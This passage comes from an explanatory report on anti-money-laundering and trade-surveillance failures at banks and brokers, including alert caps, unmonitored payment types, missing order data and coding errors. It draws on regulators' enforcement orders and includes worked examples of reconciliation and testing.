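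Prosecutors charged U.S. Bancorp with two felonies and agreed to seek their dismissal after two years if it complied with the settlement. The company paid $528 million, consisting of a $453 million forfeiture and a $75 million OCC penalty, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million but required only $70 million on top of the prosecutors' settlement. Another $15 million for the Federal Reserve brought the total to $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018).

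The caps explain only part of this. The bank also left money transfers by non-customers out of its monitoring and failed to report Scott Tucker, a customer later convicted over an illegal payday-lending scheme. The software did raise an alert on the account of a brother of Tucker's, but an analyst closed it before getting answers to the questions it prompted.

In March 2020 FinCEN also imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, under a consent order. It was FinCEN's first penalty against a bank compliance officer, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* (2020). FinCEN held LaFontaine responsible for failing to prevent the bank's violations during his tenure, citing the capped alerts and the shortage of staff.

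Under the Bank Secrecy Act, individuals as well as firms can face civil penalties, and recklessness is enough for either. FinCEN had already told the industry that it considered it reckless to cap alerts based on staffing. Officers at U.S. Bank had also sent and received written warnings. The 2018 papers do not name those officers, but they establish that the leaders of the compliance department knew of the risk by 2009.

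### Three alerts a day at ING

Dutch prosecutors found the same practice at ING, which settled in September 2018 over failings between 2010 and 2016. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation Houston* (2020) says that for certain categories of suspicious activity, ING's system stopped monitoring for the day once it had raised a set number of alerts. The limit was three for several categories, and ING handled about 340 million payments a month in 2017. Staff called this "capping" or "topping" and set the limits largely by how many people were available. An internal recommendation to adjust the system to "reduce the workload" carries the comment "is being done already".

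With so few places, the ranking mattered a great deal, and the system ranked accounts only by the percentage change from their usual activity. In the prosecutors' example, a €10,000 payment on an account whose usual activity is €100 ranks above a €99 million payment on an account whose usual activity is €1 million, because the first is 100 times the usual amount and the second is 99 times.

For a few years, U.S. Bank at least measured what it was missing, but ING conceded in an internal memo that it had monitored only "the tip of the iceberg" without sampling the remaining alerts. The number of missed signals is now practically impossible to establish, because the system kept no results and ING would have to reload hundreds of millions of old transactions into it.

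A higher limit would not have been enough on its own. One company, which prosecutors accuse of laundering money on Curaçao, received about €150 million through its ING account. Staff dismissed all 49 alerts the system raised on it, almost without investigation.

ING paid €775 million. Of this, €100 million was money the bank had saved by employing too few compliance staff, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ING pays 775 million due to serious shortcomings in money laundering prevention* (2018). Confiscating the savings separately is a sensible response to a cap on alerts, since banks cap alerts mainly to save money.

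Prosecutors charged no individuals in 2018. They reasoned that three divisions shared responsibility, none of them saw the whole picture, and senior managers did not fully know how serious the problems were. But a Dutch appeal court ordered the prosecution of the former chief executive in December 2020, DutchNews.nl (2020) reported. ING objected that the prosecutors' investigation had found no grounds for a case.

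### Automatic closing at Community Federal

Community Federal Savings Bank, in Queens, New York, had only $866 million in assets at the end of 2025. But it provides US dollar accounts for the money-transfer firm Wise and issues a prepaid card for Crypto.com, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*. Its payments business had grown quickly since 2020. In a consent order signed in April 2026 and published in May, the OCC found that the bank had not adequately tuned its monitoring system to this business.

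The bank also used an automated triage system that closed some alerts without human review. The OCC found that faults in the system's "logic, data, and methodology" caused it to close alerts that needed further review, and that it "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts". The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings.

Faults at the two stages compound. In a hypothetical case where the monitoring system catches 60% of reportable activity and the triage system passes on 70% of that, investigators see 42% of the total.

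The OCC did not name a supplier or say whether the bank had built or bought the triage system, or whether the system used fixed rules or machine learning. Faulty "logic" and "data" could occur in either kind of system. The order is therefore not evidence about AI in particular, though it does concern an automated system that made decisions investigators would otherwise have made.

A high closure rate is not in itself a fault. If 95% of alerts are false alarms, a perfect triage system would close 95% of alerts. Community Federal's system closed the wrong alerts, which no one could have learned from the rate alone. The OCC also criticised the bank's internal auditor for missing weaknesses in the programme and failing to test high-risk areas effectively. Nothing in the order suggests that managers knew of the triage faults and hid them, as officials at U.S. Bank had hidden the caps.

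The OCC ordered an outside review of the whole anti-money-laundering programme, a new independent testing programme, controls to ensure that suspicious-activity monitoring works as intended, and an independent lookback. It did not require separate validation of the triage system, although its 2024 order against Bank of America required regular independent validation of monitoring systems. An outside consultant would probably examine the triage system anyway, but the bank could complete the listed steps without setting up regular checks on the alerts it closes. The order carried no fine. The bank told American Banker that it had begun improving its compliance before the order and that the work was well under way.

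### When filtering is justified

Every bank has to leave some alerts unread. U.S. Bank's lookbacks generated 24,179 additional alerts, which led to 2,121 SARs, or about one for every 11 alerts, so investigators would have spent most of their time on innocent customers. At half a day per alert, the work would have occupied nearly 100 people for six months, about three times as many investigators as the bank had in 2012.

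The 9% is far below the yields of 30% to 80% in the bank's tests, but the two are compatible. The bank tested items just below the limits, where one would expect the most suspicious unread activity. The lookbacks covered a much wider range of transactions, including the unmonitored money transfers. The bank could therefore have defended leaving some alerts unread, but not those it had tested.

Limited staff can also be a legitimate reason to move investigators from a poor detector to a better one. U.S. Bank gave this reason for cutting the Security Blanket quota, since Queries were more likely to find suspicious activity. The decision would have been reasonable if the bank had then let the most productive Queries run without caps.

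According to the statement of facts that U.S. Bancorp accepted, a bank must test its thresholds, document why they suit its risks, have someone independent validate the system, and assign enough staff for those risks and the volume of transactions. Staffing should therefore depend on the thresholds. A bank that cannot hire enough investigators can slow the growth of the business that produces the alerts, but neither U.S. Bank nor Community Federal did so.

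A bank that filters out alerts without evidence that they are harmless is suppressing them, and good evidence takes more work to get than it might appear. Suppose a triage system closes 9,000 of 10,000 alerts, and investigators re-examine 300 of the closed ones at random and find nothing reportable. When a sample contains no reportable alerts, the upper limit on the share that are reportable, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the sample size. Here that is 1%, or 90 of the closed alerts. If the 1,000 alerts that reached investigators produced 400 SARs, the system could still be missing 90 of 490 reportable alerts, or 18%. A clean sample of 3,000 would lower the limit to 9 alerts, but would take 1,500 working days at half a day per alert. A bank could spread this work over several months, as long as it keeps the closed alerts and does not change the system in the meantime.

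## TD Bank, UBS and American Express: monitoring that did not follow the business

US regulators penalised TD Bank, UBS's American brokerage and American Express between October 2024 and October 2026. Much of these firms' business raised no alerts because the monitoring covered it badly or left it out, whereas U.S. Bank, ING and Community Federal held back or discarded alerts.

### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

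TD Bank, a US subsidiary of Toronto-Dominion of Canada, was the tenth-largest bank in the United States when it pleaded guilty in October 2024. The criminal settlement was $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty, its largest on a bank, and the OCC (2024) imposed one of $450 million. The bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account, which supplies most of the detail here.

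The bank installed its monitoring system in 2008 with scenarios that the vendor supplied ready-made. According to FinCEN, it did not consider whether they suited its products. The system recognised payments by transaction codes, and the bank never set up codes for much of its business. The gaps included:

- 98% of domestic payments over ACH, the network that carries wages, bills and many app payments
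- nearly all cheques and similar instruments
- about half of funds transfers, including international debit card purchases
- more than $100 billion of payments through Venmo, PayPal and similar apps

The Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* states that 92% of the bank's transaction volume went unmonitored from 1 January 2018 to 12 April 2024. The IRS puts the unmonitored volume at $18.3 trillion, so the bank monitored about $1.6 trillion. Most of the unmonitored money was presumably wages, rent and bills, so the bank did not necessarily miss 92% of the laundering.

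In 2012, staff who had found the ACH gap proposed a scenario to monitor domestic ACH payments, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal assessment in 2017 recorded "no active ACH monitoring" for these payments. Later assessments wrongly listed ACH as covered, because the system did monitor some international ACH payments and nobody tested which transactions reached it. In 2018 the bank also lowered its risk rating for ACH from high to medium without recording a reason. When a regulator identified the gap, the bank replied that it had historically rated ACH as low risk, but it could not find any document to support this.

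### Years without a new scenario

TD Bank added no scenarios to its monitoring system from 2014 through 2022, according to the Justice Department. FinCEN mentions a dozen additions between 2013 and 2015, so the freeze may have begun slightly later. Two software projects prolonged the freeze. In late 2016 the bank began upgrading its monitoring system and paused all changes to scenarios until the upgrade was complete. It expected to finish in October 2017 but took until December 2019. By then it was considering a different vendor. It chose one in early 2021, paused changes again, and didn't begin installing the new system until August 2024. Staff proposed six new scenarios between 2017 and 2021, and the bank implemented none of them in that period.

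The bank launched Zelle, a service for quick payments between individuals, in April 2017, during the upgrade. Its anti-money-laundering staff had identified laundering risks before the launch, and afterward they asked for scenarios designed for the product. Instead, the bank monitored Zelle through its debit card scenarios for three years. In April 2020 it gave Zelle payments their own codes and added the payments to scenarios designed for wires.

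One of these scenarios raised an alert when a personal account received at least two transfers totaling $10,000 or more within five business days. Zelle had a limit of $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days. The average Zelle payment at the bank was about $250, so an account would have needed about 40 payments of average size in a working week to trigger the alert. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from such scenarios, but it cited them to at least one regulator as evidence that it monitored Zelle, without giving the thresholds.

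In October 2020, staff requested a scenario to detect rapid series of Zelle payments, which could indicate terrorist financing. The bank finished its analysis in November 2021 and introduced the scenario in February 2023. In late 2021, managers said that developing new scenarios was "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required.

### The flat budget and the warnings

TD Bank executives called their budget policy the "flat cost paradigm". From 2017 to 2019, spending on anti-money-laundering work stayed roughly level while the bank's assets grew. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer and its global head of anti-money-laundering both listed staying within the flat budget as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments.

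A new monitoring scenario costs money to build, and investigators then have to review its alerts. The same concern about cost limited changes to the bank's list of high-risk countries. Managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false positives, so staff could remove countries from the list but not add them.

The bank received warnings from several sources. FinCEN and the OCC acted against it in 2013 for failing to report a Ponzi scheme. A validation in 2015 found the bank's methods for tuning scenarios statistically inadequate, and another in 2017 recommended that it look for missed crime as well as false alarms. In 2018 internal auditors found that the scenarios omitted some countries that the bank considered high-risk. In 2020 they found that half of the mandatory scenario reviews had been outstanding for three years.

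These warnings mostly concerned scenarios the bank already had. The auditors did not properly test the coverage assessments, so they missed the far larger problem of payments that no scenario covered. The size of that problem became clear in the summer of 2023, as the bank prepared its new system. A consultant warned that alerts would rise sharply, partly because the new system would include cheques and more wires. One internal presentation estimated that the system would cover an extra $220 billion of transactions a month, an increase of 123%. Executives received at least four presentations on the difference in coverage by February 2024, but neither added controls nor told regulators. The bank began to act only after one of its regulators learned of the gaps.

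The OCC found that TD Bank had pursued growth without an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. Its order capped the bank's total assets at their September 2024 level until the bank complied. The bank also needed the OCC's agreement before adding any product with a medium or high risk of money laundering.

### Cash from a group of metals dealers

In February 2021 TD Bank opened accounts for a group of New York companies that said they dealt in precious metals. FinCEN calls them Customer Group A. They almost immediately began depositing large volumes of cash and soon moved more than 99% of it to other banks, some of it overseas. The suspicious transactions totaled roughly $200 million, mostly in 2021 and 2022.

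TD Bank once had a monitoring scenario for large cash deposits in commercial accounts, but managers "paused" it in 2011, supposedly for a short time, and left it off for at least ten years. According to FinCEN, the scenario would have raised more than 150 alerts on Customer Group A had it been running. The bank filed its first report on the group in April 2022, more than a year after the deposits began and after several subpoenas. The pause also helped Da Ying Sze, who moved more than $400 million through the bank and later pleaded guilty to money laundering.

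More alerts might not have been enough. Branch staff had already referred the group's "excessive" cash deposits to investigators, and other scenarios did raise alerts. Investigators closed alerts if the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels", because they assumed that two firms in the same trade had an innocent reason to deal with each other. They could not have closed the missing alerts this way, though, because those would have concerned cash deposits, which have no other party.

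### UBS's unfinished repair

UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's US brokerage, had promised to close the gap in its monitoring years before its second penalty. In December 2018 it settled with FinCEN for $14.5 million, partly because its monitoring system did not capture the other party to a foreign-currency wire or that party's country. For retail accounts, the system monitored only the dollars that entered or left. UBS told FinCEN that it expected a new system to cover the wires by mid-2019.

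Within weeks, senior executives knew that UBS would miss that date, but the firm did not tell FinCEN. The new system started in March 2021, and its faults lasted into the second quarter of 2023. In 2026 FinCEN penalised UBS again, for $125 million, and UBS admitted the violations. UBS had failed to properly monitor more than 50,000 wires worth over $10 billion, according to FinCEN's announcement, or more than 61,500 worth over $10.5 billion, according to the order. FINRA fined UBS $20 million in parallel and also treated the failure as a repeat violation.

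While it waited for the new system, UBS checked wires in commodities accounts with a spreadsheet, according to FinCEN. Employees produced it at most once a quarter by following a dozen steps, querying four systems and pasting the results into Excel. Retail accounts had no such check. The spreadsheet sometimes picked up retail wires by mistake, but investigators closed those alerts as "generated in error" or out of scope without asking what else was monitoring the wires.

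UBS then connected the new system to a partial feed of wires instead of the complete end-of-day feed. A one-month sample later showed that more than 5% of foreign-currency wires never reached the system and about another 12% arrived without some details of the other party. Some wires dropped out because a payments team had shortened a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD". The system also had no exception queue (a list of records it could not process), so staff had no routine way to notice the missing wires.

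After the launch, UBS's monthly reports on its monitoring model's performance identified no problems. No department was responsible for tracing the wire data back to its sources and checking that they matched. UBS began to understand the gap only around May 2022, prompted by FinCEN's investigation. A review of past transactions led to late reports on thousands of suspicious ones, worth about $250 million, according to Finance Magnates' *UBS Faces $125 Million FinCEN Penalty in Four-Regulator AML Case*.

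### American Express and the wrong risk assessment

American Express National Bank mainly issues credit and charge cards and offers a fairly narrow range of deposit accounts. On 8 October 2026 the OCC announced a $350 million penalty against it. The OCC found that the bank's assessment of its laundering risks had focused on the deposit accounts and had not sufficiently addressed the cards (*OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures*, 2026). Over about a decade, the bank failed to promptly identify and sufficiently report some $13 billion of suspected trade-based laundering. The Federal Reserve (2026) took parallel action against the parent company.

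A risk assessment rates the danger of laundering in each of a bank's products, customer groups and locations. Banks use it to decide which monitoring scenarios to run and where to assign investigators, so a mistake in the assessment affects every later stage. Scenarios for deposit accounts look for patterns such as structured cash, which a card-based scheme may not involve. For example, a trader could charge $50,000 to a card at a complicit supplier that ships nothing, then pay the card bill with criminal money. The supplier would then have $50,000 of apparently ordinary sales revenue, and nobody would have deposited cash with the card issuer.

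The OCC's announcement does not explain how the $13 billion moved. Bureaucracy Times' *American Express Hit With $350 Million Penalty After Regulators Identify $13 Billion* (2026) reports that the order concerns suspicious card charges and repayments, some of them on accounts associated with bank insiders. It adds that the bank must improve how it prioritises, suppresses and deduplicates alerts, so poor coverage of cards may not have been the only fault. The $13 billion is the amount of suspected laundering, and the OCC did not find that all of it was criminal.

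### Drift and missing coverage

Drift in a monitoring system requires a change, either in customers and products or in criminals' methods. People often blame drift whenever monitoring no longer fits a business, but a system that never covered an activity performed poorly on that activity from the start.

The difference affects what a bank can learn from its own alerts. In an invented example, 200 reportable transactions take place in a month. The bank's system raises 1,000 alerts that month, and 80 of them lead to reports, each covering one transaction.

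| Situation | Alerts | Reports | SAR yield | Share of reportable transactions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 40% |
| Half the customers, honest and criminal, move to a payment app that the scenarios do not suit | 500 | 40 | 8% | 20% |
| Half the launderers whom the system used to catch learn to stay under its thresholds | 960 | 40 | 4% | 20% |
| The bank has another product, never monitored, with 600 more reportable transactions | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 10% |

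The bank does not know the figures in the last column. When customers move, it can notice that alerts have fallen, although the yield has not changed. When criminals adapt, the yield falls. With the unmonitored product, every figure the bank can see stays at its starting value, no matter how much crime passes through the product.

Zelle at TD Bank is the clearest case of products and customers changing. A count of all alerts would not have exposed the gap in monitoring, because TD's total was still rising in 2022 and growth elsewhere can hide a weak spot. A separate count for Zelle would have exposed it, since customers made an average of about 3.7 million Zelle payments a month between the launch and the end of 2023, and the bank expected only a handful of alerts.

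The closest example of criminals changing their behaviour also comes from TD Bank, and involves funnel accounts. People deposit cash into a funnel account in one place, and someone withdraws it soon afterwards in another. TD had no branches in Latin America, yet its customers' cash withdrawals in Colombia grew by roughly 50% a year for four years. Investigators knew that criminals were targeting the bank partly because its policies differed from those of its peers.

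Existing alerts did reveal this trend. In one month of late 2020, Colombia accounted for more than 90% of the transactions that triggered a scenario for personal cash-machine activity in high-risk countries. The method was already known. FinCEN had issued an advisory on funnel accounts in 2014, and TD had switched off two scenarios for detecting them in 2013 because of poor data. The criminals seem to have changed banks more than methods. None of the three firms provides a clear case of a new technique defeating a control that had worked.

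Monitoring never properly covered TD's domestic ACH payments and cheques or UBS's foreign-currency wires. The same is probably true of American Express's cards, since they were not a new business, though the OCC says only that the bank's risk assessment addressed them insufficiently. The wires that UBS relabelled are an exception, because they had presumably reached the monitoring system until the label changed. UBS's monthly performance reports are the best evidence that a working model's statistics can look normal while part of the business goes unmonitored.

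Evidence of activity that the scenarios miss has to come from outside the alerts. In May 2021 a TD analyst was investigating possible human trafficking, which another employee had noticed and reported by hand. Many of the accounts involved used Zelle and other payment apps, but the system had raised no alerts about the activity. The analyst sent a senior manager examples of Zelle "activity that we are missing". The bank introduced its first scenario designed for Zelle 21 months later.

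## JPMorgan: trading data that never reached the surveillance system

For about seven years, more than 99% of the order messages on one exchange never reached the surveillance software that JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, used there. JPMorgan says it did not know about this gap until 2021, whereas managers at TD Bank knew that their monitoring left out certain payments. In 2024 three US regulators penalised JPMorgan for this gap and for smaller ones on other venues, with at least 30 venues affected in all.

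### What a rule against spoofing needs

A trading venue is an exchange or electronic platform where buyers and sellers meet. Traders send it messages to place, change or cancel orders, and the venue sends a message back when an order trades. A large bank trades on dozens of venues with different message formats. It has to set up a feed from each one and translate the messages into a common format before surveillance software can use them.

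Suppose, as an invented example, that a trader wants to sell 20 futures contracts for more than the market currently offers:

| Time | Message | Side | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | New order | Sell | 20 |
| 10:00:01.0 | New order | Buy | 500 |
| 10:00:01.8 | Trade | Sell | 20 |
| 10:00:02.1 | Cancellation | Buy | 500 |

The order for 500 makes demand look strong, so somebody pays the higher price for the 20. The trader then cancels the 500 before anyone can fill them. A simple scenario could raise an alert whenever an account trades and, within a second, cancels an order on the opposite side at least ten times as large. This example would trigger the alert, because the trader cancels an order 25 times as large 0.3 seconds after the trade.

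To apply this rule, the software needs the account's identity, exact times, and records of the trade, the cancellation and the original buy order. It needs the original order because a cancellation may carry only an order number and no size. Without the cancellations, the order for 500 looks genuine. A record of completed trades shows only an ordinary sale of 20 contracts, because the deceptive order never traded.

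### Seven years of missing orders

JPMorgan began using an outside supplier's system for futures surveillance in about 2014. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, found that the bank had not configured certain data feeds to give the system complete data. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2024), billions of order messages from one unnamed US exchange bypassed surveillance between 2014 and 2021.

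JPMorgan told the CFTC that most of these messages came from three algorithmic trading firms with sponsored access. A client with sponsored access connects directly to the exchange instead of through the bank's systems. The bank is still responsible for monitoring the client's activity, so it needs a copy of the orders from the exchange.

The bank did check quarterly whether some of its surveillance data was complete. It exempted feeds that came directly from exchanges, assuming that an exchange was a "golden source" whose data needed no testing. An exchange probably does keep the best record of its own orders, but a bank can still fail to receive that record, as JPMorgan did.

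In September 2020, nine months before it discovered the gaps, JPMorgan settled CFTC charges that it had spoofed and manipulated metals and Treasury futures between 2008 and 2016. It told the agency at the time that its systems now monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. That number may well have been correct, since a bank can be connected to an exchange and still miss nearly all the orders on it.

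The CFTC's order records JPMorgan's statement that it was unaware of the gaps in 2020, but does not conclude whether the bank had misled anyone. *JPMorgan resolves trade surveillance matter with the CFTC for $100 million*, published by the bank's law firm, Davis Polk, says that the firm's negotiations removed "prejudicial language" about the bank's earlier statements. The order is therefore weak evidence on whether the bank misled anyone, though JPMorgan admitted the order's findings on the size and causes of the gaps.

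JPMorgan staff found the problem in June 2021 while adding a new exchange. The CFTC does not say what they noticed, but connecting an exchange makes people examine feed settings they otherwise have little reason to open. The bank told its regulators that year, and a global review then revealed more gaps. The bank says it had fixed them all by 2023.

No regulator has published what share of JPMorgan's total order flow went unmonitored. In its report for the second quarter of 2024, the company said the gaps were a fraction of activity across its commercial and investment bank, but that the gap on one venue was significant.

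### Penalties without proven misconduct

In March 2024 the OCC (2024) imposed a penalty of $250 million on JPMorgan's main bank, and the Federal Reserve (2024) fined the parent company about $98.2 million. The CFTC's penalty in May was $200 million, but it credited $50 million from each of the other two:

- headline penalties = 250 + 98.2 + 200 = $548.2 million
- credits = 50 + 50 = $100 million
- amount paid = $448.2 million

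The regulators' cases against JPMorgan did not depend on catching a spoofer. The CFTC relied on its Regulation 166.3, which requires registered firms to supervise their business diligently. Breaking this rule is a violation in itself, so the agency has to show only that a firm's supervisory system was inadequate or that the firm did not carry out its supervision diligently. It had applied the same rule in 2023 to Advantage Futures, which had failed to ensure that its customers' order data went through surveillance. The OCC found "unsafe or unsound practices", a standard for how a bank runs its business. Lambert (2024), in *JP Morgan Fined for Trading Platform Surveillance Gaps*, noted that neither the OCC nor the Federal Reserve cited actual misconduct or direct harm to customers.

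JPMorgan has since reviewed the missing data and says it found no misconduct by employees and no harm to clients or the market. The bank had an interest in that result, and surveillance rules can miss abuse even when the data is complete. Still, the finding is more credible than a bare assurance, because the OCC required reports on the review and the CFTC required the bank to list any misconduct connected with the gaps.

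Almost $450 million is a heavy penalty for a fault that the bank reported itself and that may have hidden no misconduct, and it could make other firms slower to report their own faults. But if regulators had to prove misconduct first, the firms that monitored their trading least would often be the hardest to penalise. Exchanges also monitor their own markets, so they might have detected abuse in the missing orders, but JPMorgan could not have known that they would.

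The OCC also barred the bank from joining new trading venues without the regulator's agreement. This restricted growth, but it also meant the bank had to explain its controls for each new venue before trading there. The Federal Reserve ended its action in December 2025 (Price, 2025, *Fed Terminates 3 Actions Against Credit Suisse, JPMorgan*). The OCC ended its own in March 2026 and, Banking Dive reported, gave no detailed reasons.

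### Counting messages at both ends

JPMorgan's quarterly check was a form of reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same events and explaining the differences. For trade surveillance, a bank counts a day's messages at the venue, counts the messages for that day in the surveillance system, and investigates any difference. The figures for one day might look like this (all invented):

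| Venue | Messages at the venue | Messages in the system | Missing | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000,000 | 39,998,000 | 0.005% | Messages near midnight carry the next day's date |
| B | 9,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 0% | None apparent |
| C | 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 99.2% | Nobody connected the feed for sponsored clients |
| All | 50,000,000 | 49,006,000 | 2% | |

A manager who saw only the bottom row might accept a 2% shortfall as normal. The loss at Venue C is obvious only when the bank checks each venue separately.

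Equal counts do not prove that the data is complete either. The feed from Venue B might drop 50,000 cancellations and deliver 50,000 new orders twice, and the totals would still match. The bank should therefore count each type of message separately. It should also count the messages that lack a time or an account identifier, since the spoofing rule cannot use them.

The count at the venue has to be independent of the feed, because counting the messages in the file the bank received shows only whether the system loaded that file. For most orders, the bank can use its own order records as the second count. Sponsored clients' orders never pass through the bank's order systems, so for them it may need daily totals from the exchange. Records of completed trades offer a rougher check. They would reveal a problem if, for example, three algorithmic firms traded heavily on an exchange but the surveillance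 system held almost no orders from it.

A venue missing from the bank's list has no row in the table. The OCC found that JPMorgan had not established adequate governance over the venues where it was active, and its order requires a complete inventory of them. The order also requires automated reconciliation of order and trade data, other controls where automation isn't possible, and a check on how changing one system could affect the systems before and after it.

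### Why testing the rule does not help

Banks usually test a detection rule by running it on stored messages, varying its settings and reviewing the alerts. Every one of these tests uses data that has already arrived. Suppose a rule catches 90% of the spoofing in the messages it receives:

- if all the spoofing is in those messages, the bank catches 90% of it
- if 1% of the spoofing is in those messages, the bank catches 0.9% × 1 = 0.9%

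The test result is 90% in both cases. Better settings might raise it to 95%, but in the second case the true figure would rise only from 0.9% to 0.95%. Below-threshold testing also misses data that never reached the surveillance system.

An artificial case of spoofing may not expose the gap either. If testers load it straight into the surveillance system, the rule will catch it even if real orders are getting lost on the way there. A more useful test is for staff to take a few real orders from the exchange's or the client's records and look for them in the surveillance system. On the exchange where JPMorgan's gap was worst, if staff had picked two orders at random from the whole period, the chance of finding both would have been less than one in 10,000.

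### Silent faults at other firms

Two weeks before the CFTC's order, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) described surveillance failures at three unnamed firms in *Market Watch 79* (2024). One of them, Firm A, had bought a system that looked for insider dealing by matching large price moves with the release of news, but nobody had switched on the news feed. The insider-dealing rule needed both inputs, so it raised no alerts for more than three years. Firm A found out when the FCA asked about a suspicious trade that the firm had not reported.

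Firm A might have noticed that it was getting no alerts, but the other two firms had no such clue. Firm C's case closely resembles JPMorgan's. The firm gave some clients sponsored access to a venue and believed that its surveillance system received their order data every day, but for several years the data did not arrive. Data on the firm's other orders did arrive and produced alerts, which may have convinced staff that everything was working. The FCA says similar problems with sponsored access have occurred at other firms.

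A coding error at Firm B hid possible insider dealing in bonds that the firm seldom traded. The firm still received a reasonable number of good-quality alerts, some of which led to reports to the FCA. The compliance team learned of the error only when staff on the trading side reported a suspicion and the team could find no matching alert.

The FCA also reviewed how nine investment banks tested one kind of surveillance rule in 2023. The rule was meant to detect front-running, in which a trader who knows of a client's order trades ahead of it. Most of the banks ran some kind of test every year, but about half concentrated on setting parameters, such as how large a price move should trigger an alert. At Firm A, no price threshold would have produced an alert while the news feed was off. The FCA acknowledges that nine banks and one type of rule are too few to describe the industry, but the result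 helps explain how annual testing can miss such faults.

The FCA found that some firms put changes through so many stages of validation that they were slow to act, and it questioned whether the extra validation improved results. It suggested that firms consider frequent light checks as an alternative to occasional deep ones. A daily message count would be one such light check.

### Citigroup's unfinished list of gaps

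Citigroup Global Markets, the American bank's broker-dealer in London, knew its surveillance had gaps but did not finish identifying them. The Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in July 2016, covered more markets than the earlier law and required firms to monitor orders as well as trades, and to look for attempted abuse. Firms therefore had to work out which kinds of abuse their existing systems could not detect.

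The surveillance team made a spreadsheet to rate how well the firm could detect each type of abuse in each product, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022). Each row was a type of abuse and each column a product, so one cell might cover spoofing in government bonds. The team coloured every cell red, amber or green. Such a grid complements reconciliation, because a message count can't show that the firm has no rule for a particular kind of abuse.

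The first version left out many of the manipulative practices listed in the detailed European rules, because the team had not yet considered those rules. It also did not indicate which gaps were most dangerous. The FCA had advised the firm in January 2015 to assess its market-abuse risks and use the results to guide its surveillance plans.

On 29 June 2016 a second compliance team, which advised on products, declined to approve the spreadsheet. A week later the same team marked the firm's project on the new regulation as complete, and in October the board heard that implementation was finished. Staff responsible for the project later gave the FCA conflicting accounts of whether it had included surveillance.

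But work on the spreadsheet continued, and by August 2017 it listed several hundred gaps. The firm told the FCA in November that its work was incomplete. It then assessed the risks from scratch and closed the most significant gaps by the end of 2018. The FCA fined the firm £12,553,800, after a 30% discount for settling.

The firm's progress reports made the project look complete, but the spreadsheet had hundreds of red and amber cells. The directors needed the spreadsheet, or at least a count of the gaps. The project tracker had no entry for the missing work, so it could not show that work as late.

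### Canaccord's unread reports

Staff at the broker Canaccord Genuity often left reports from its surveillance software unread for months or years. The firm was one of the five largest market makers in cheap shares traded outside the main exchanges, a market prone to manipulation. Between 2018 and 2022 it executed nearly $70 billion of trades in shares priced below five dollars. Its main protection was a set of automatic reports, each designed to flag one warning sign, such as a wash sale, in which the same owner is on both sides of a trade.

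FinCEN found in March 2026 that the reports were also poor. Staff had set some parameters to reduce the volume of activity in the reports rather than to find suspicious trades, and they were slow to correct design flaws and data errors. Many of the reviewers lacked the training or experience to use the reports properly. Preliminary results from a lookback show that Canaccord failed to file at least 160 suspicious activity reports, which FinCEN estimates concern thousands of transactions.

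FINRA had identified the weakness long before. In 2013 it recommended that Canaccord introduce more automated reports, and Canaccord promised in writing to do so. In 2016 FINRA examiners found that the firm's controls did not adequately look for wash trades and several other forms of manipulation, although it dealt in nearly 4,500 very low-priced securities. Canaccord again promised improvements and made some of them. FinCEN attributes the failures fundamentally to a lack of resources for compliance.

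When FINRA later asked for proof that staff were reviewing the reports, two compliance employees falsified the records. Noste, Rosenbaum and Schonberger (2026), lawyers who analysed the case, report nearly 400 allegedly backdated documents. Canaccord investigated and dismissed the two employees. Mondaq reports that the SEC and FINRA settled for $20 million each, but these amounts overlap with FinCEN's penalty. Global Relay's *Canaccord Genuity fined record $80m by US regulators* puts the combined total for all three at $80 million, with $5 million suspended until the firm completes a satisfactory lookback.

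Reconciliation can cover this last stage too. If the software runs 20 reports on each of 250 trading days, it produces 5,000 a year, and the firm can compare that total with the number staff have reviewed. The count of reviewed reports should come from a log that the system writes when someone opens a report, since reviewers can backdate a form they fill in themselves. Even an accurate log shows only that someone opened the report. FINRA's examiners went further in 2016, when they read the firm's records on more than 50 flagged transactions and found that its investigations did not appear adequate.

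## Coinbase Europe and Metro Bank: coding errors that silenced the system

Unlike the surveillance software at JPMorgan, Coinbase Europe's monitoring system received customers' transactions, but coding errors stopped it from checking many of them against lists of suspect addresses. The Central Bank of Ireland fined the company €21.5 million in November 2025. Metro Bank in Britain and Commonwealth Bank of Australia had already paid penalties over equally small faults, such as a wrong date and a missing four-digit code.

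### Five scenarios out of 21

Coinbase Europe is the Dublin subsidiary of the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It outsourced its transaction monitoring to a sister company in the United States, Coinbase Inc., whose system ran 21 scenarios. Five of these compared the blockchain address in each transaction (roughly, a crypto account number) with lists of addresses suspected of high-risk activity. They were supposed to raise an alert if a customer dealt with a listed address, directly or indirectly.

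According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025), three configuration faults caused the system to miss some of these matches. The notice doesn't describe the faults in detail, but Coinbase gave an example, reported by Banking Dive, in which its programming overlooked wallet addresses containing special characters such as "&".

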